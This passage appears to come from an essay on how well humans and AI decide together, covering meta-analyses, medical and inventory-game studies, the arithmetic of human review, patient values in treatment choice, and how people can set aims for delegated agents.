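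Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the last two rows. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI.

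A little arithmetic shows how a careful reviewer can do harm. Suppose the AI chooses between two options and is wrong with probability $p$. The reviewer corrects a share $c$ of its errors and wrongly overrides a share $f$ of its correct answers. Review then changes accuracy by

$$p\,c - (1-p)\,f.$$

If a reviewer corrects 30% of an AI's errors ($c$) and spoils 5% of its correct answers ($f$), reviewing an AI that is right 70% of the time raises accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. Reviewing one that is right 90% of the time lowers accuracy by 1.5 points, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil. This reviewer lowers accuracy once the AI is right more than about 86% of the time.

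### Results with stronger models

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that those experiments came before today's leading language models and mostly used simpler programs that sort cases into categories. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies. The agents collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.35).

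The gap shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments, and the researchers' own checks on the agents' work were small. Because they included only peer-reviewed papers, the newest models are largely missing. Still, the new set of studies hardly overlaps with the old one and shows an effect in the same direction.

In a randomised trial reported in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), 101 American physicians wrote treatment plans for cases that general doctors had referred to specialists. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but leading models working alone still scored higher. Physicians who used the AI exchanged fewer than two messages with it per case on average, and they often left out good advice it had given them. If they had added all its recommendations to their own, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the plans they submitted and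 those of the models alone, so the physicians did know things the AI missed. For rare diseases, *RareLens* (2026) reports that a specialised model handled 21.3% of cases successfully from start to finish, compared with 10.0% for physicians using it and 0.8% for physicians without it.

Choosing between a person's answer and an AI's according to how confident each was barely improved accuracy in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), which used questions that included reading long documents and detecting deception. GPT-5-mini alone was right 68.9% of the time, and this method raised that to 69.3%. A perfect choice would have reached about 78%, because people were right where the model was wrong on 8.9% of the questions. But the model was almost as confident when wrong as when right. Showing people the AI's suggestions doesn't solve the problem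 either. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, a study with 416 human raters, that such help made people correct the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose.

Sometimes, though, people who decide with an AI's advice do better than the AI alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 participants managed a shop's stock in a classroom game. The AI alone scored 0.482 on a scaled measure of profit, while people who saw its recommendation before deciding scored 0.534. They stepped in when the AI had misjudged the situation, such as when it failed to detect that a delivery would never arrive.

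Players of that game saw the consequences of each order before placing the next, which few other experiments allow. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten gave participants feedback on whether their decisions had been right. When people got AI explanations but no feedback, the combination did clearly worse than the better partner (−0.31). With both, it tended to do better than that partner (+0.30), though this estimate rests on 24 results and is compatible with no gain. No study varied the feedback experimentally, so the link may have other causes. Still, the finding suggests that many experiments asked people to judge an adviser whose record they had no way to learn.

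### Time, attention and the wish to delegate

A reviewer may improve decisions, but not by enough to justify the time review takes. Wu and colleagues argue that continuous case-by-case review by doctors is neither scalable nor mentally sustainable as AI systems produce more recommendations. Delay can also harm patients. In their cases, doing nothing carried a risk of severe harm 37% of the time, compared with 24.6% for the worst AI system's advice. For a patient who waits months to see a specialist, the risk may be closer to that of doing nothing than to that of receiving the specialist's care.

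People also want to delegate some decisions. Experienced users of Anthropic's programming agent often let it run without approving each action. A wish not to be consulted is itself a preference, and an assistant ignores it by repeatedly asking about minor details such as seat colours.

A person's wish to let an AI decide alone deserves less weight when they misunderstand the risk, as with users who wrote rules that permitted far more than they probably realised. The wish also counts only for decisions about the person's own affairs. A manager who is tired of reading applications can't agree on the applicants' behalf to let an AI choose among them.

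### Choosing a treatment and reading a scan

Defenders of human involvement can object that most of these experiments score decisions against a correct answer, and so miss people's distinctive contribution, which is judging what matters. Vaccaro and colleagues partly accepted this in 2024, saying that their conclusion held only for the kinds of performance the experiments had measured. Xu and colleagues think that people are still needed to judge whether a model's behaviour matches human intentions. Vasileiou and colleagues think people are better at setting goals, interpreting risks in the light of values, and recognising when a logically valid conclusion is unacceptable.

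The reply succeeds for many choices of treatment. Suppose surgery gives a patient with throat cancer an 80% chance of survival but takes away their voice, while radiotherapy gives a 70% chance and preserves it. Suppose also that the patient values survival with a voice at 1, survival without it at $v$, and death at 0. Surgery is then worth $0.8v$ and radiotherapy 0.7, so surgery is better only if $v$ is above 0.875. A model may estimate the two survival rates better than any doctor, but $v$ could be 0.95 for one patient and 0.6 for a singer. If a test marks surgery as correct for both, it will count the singer's choice of radiotherapy as an error. In the trial by Wu and colleagues, specialists rated each possible action for benefit and harm, so a plan could score well even if nobody had asked what the patient wanted.

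However, this argument supports a role for the patient, and only indirectly one for the doctor. A doctor who overrules the AI without asking the patient about $v$ is also guessing. The argument also shows only that the patient has to supply $v$, and a machine could do the multiplication afterwards. The stronger reason to leave the final choice with the patient is that few people have a settled view of how much they would value life without a voice. They may have to consider the actual options, perhaps more than once, before they form one.

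The reply fails for reading a scan, because whether a lung contains a clot doesn't depend on what anyone wants. A radiologist who overrules the AI therefore needs to be right more often than it is. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team, in which an AI beat 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy. Seeing the AI's output did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, because they gave it too little weight. Rajpurkar proposes that the AI read the cases it is confident about and doctors read the rest. That would work only if the AI's confidence were a good guide to its accuracy, which it was not in the tests by Xu and colleagues.

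A person might still be worth including for factual reasons. Vaccaro and colleagues note that people could prevent rare but very harmful errors, even if they lower average accuracy.

Reading scans still requires one value judgment, about how sure the system should be before it raises the alarm. If missing a clot is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should flag any scan with more than a 1/21 chance, or about 5%, of showing a clot. Somebody has to choose that ratio, but they can choose it once for thousands of scans.

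### Setting the aims and leaving the rest

One option between having people approve every decision and having them approve none is for people to set the aims and limits and the system to decide within them. Vasileiou and colleagues describe a version in which the person sets the strategy and basic values, while the agent works through the many links between claims and evidence. Levels 3 and 4 of the scale by Feng and colleagues allow similar arrangements, and Mitchell and colleagues could accept one as long as people can still override the system.

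In another version of Baek and colleagues' stock game, the AI placed the orders and people could give it strategic guidance every four rounds. This arrangement scored 0.464, well below the 0.534 achieved when people had the final say and no better than the AI alone. Guidance at fixed intervals may have come too late to help with a lost delivery. The result is a reason for caution about using this arrangement for factual work, but it offers little evidence about values, because the game's aim was fixed in advance as making as much profit as possible.

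When the aims are the person's own, the arrangement requires more elicitation than a single decision does. An agent told to "keep travel costs down" doesn't know how much the person would pay to avoid a four-hour delay, so it needs to learn their trade-offs as well as their goals. It needs to know which limits are absolute, such as a nut allergy, and which the person would relax for a good enough reason. It also needs instructions for situations that nobody foresaw, including when to stop and ask. The agents in the *AcCoRD* shopping and travel test rarely satisfied all of a user's preferences on one task, so the results are a poor basis for letting similar agents act on those preferences for a year.

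An assistant that misjudges a person's aims will also repeat the mistake. If it overestimates how much someone minds early flights, it will make the same error on every trip. A good answer from the person likewise improves every later booking, so it is worth more when there are many bookings. If answering a question takes 1 point of effort and improves each booking by 0.05 points, the question isn't worth asking for one trip, but over 200 bookings the answer is worth 10 points.

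People can't state all of this at the outset. Researchers who took part in workshops by Arzberger and colleagues mostly noticed conflicts with their values when a model responded unexpectedly or failed at a task, and seldom because it breached a principle they already had in mind. McKinlay and colleagues likewise define value alignment as an ongoing process. An agent with standing instructions could therefore show its user a few recent decisions from time to time, including some close calls, and ask whether the user would have chosen differently. Checking five bookings out of a hundred takes far less attention than approving them all, and it gives people concrete decisions to disagree with.
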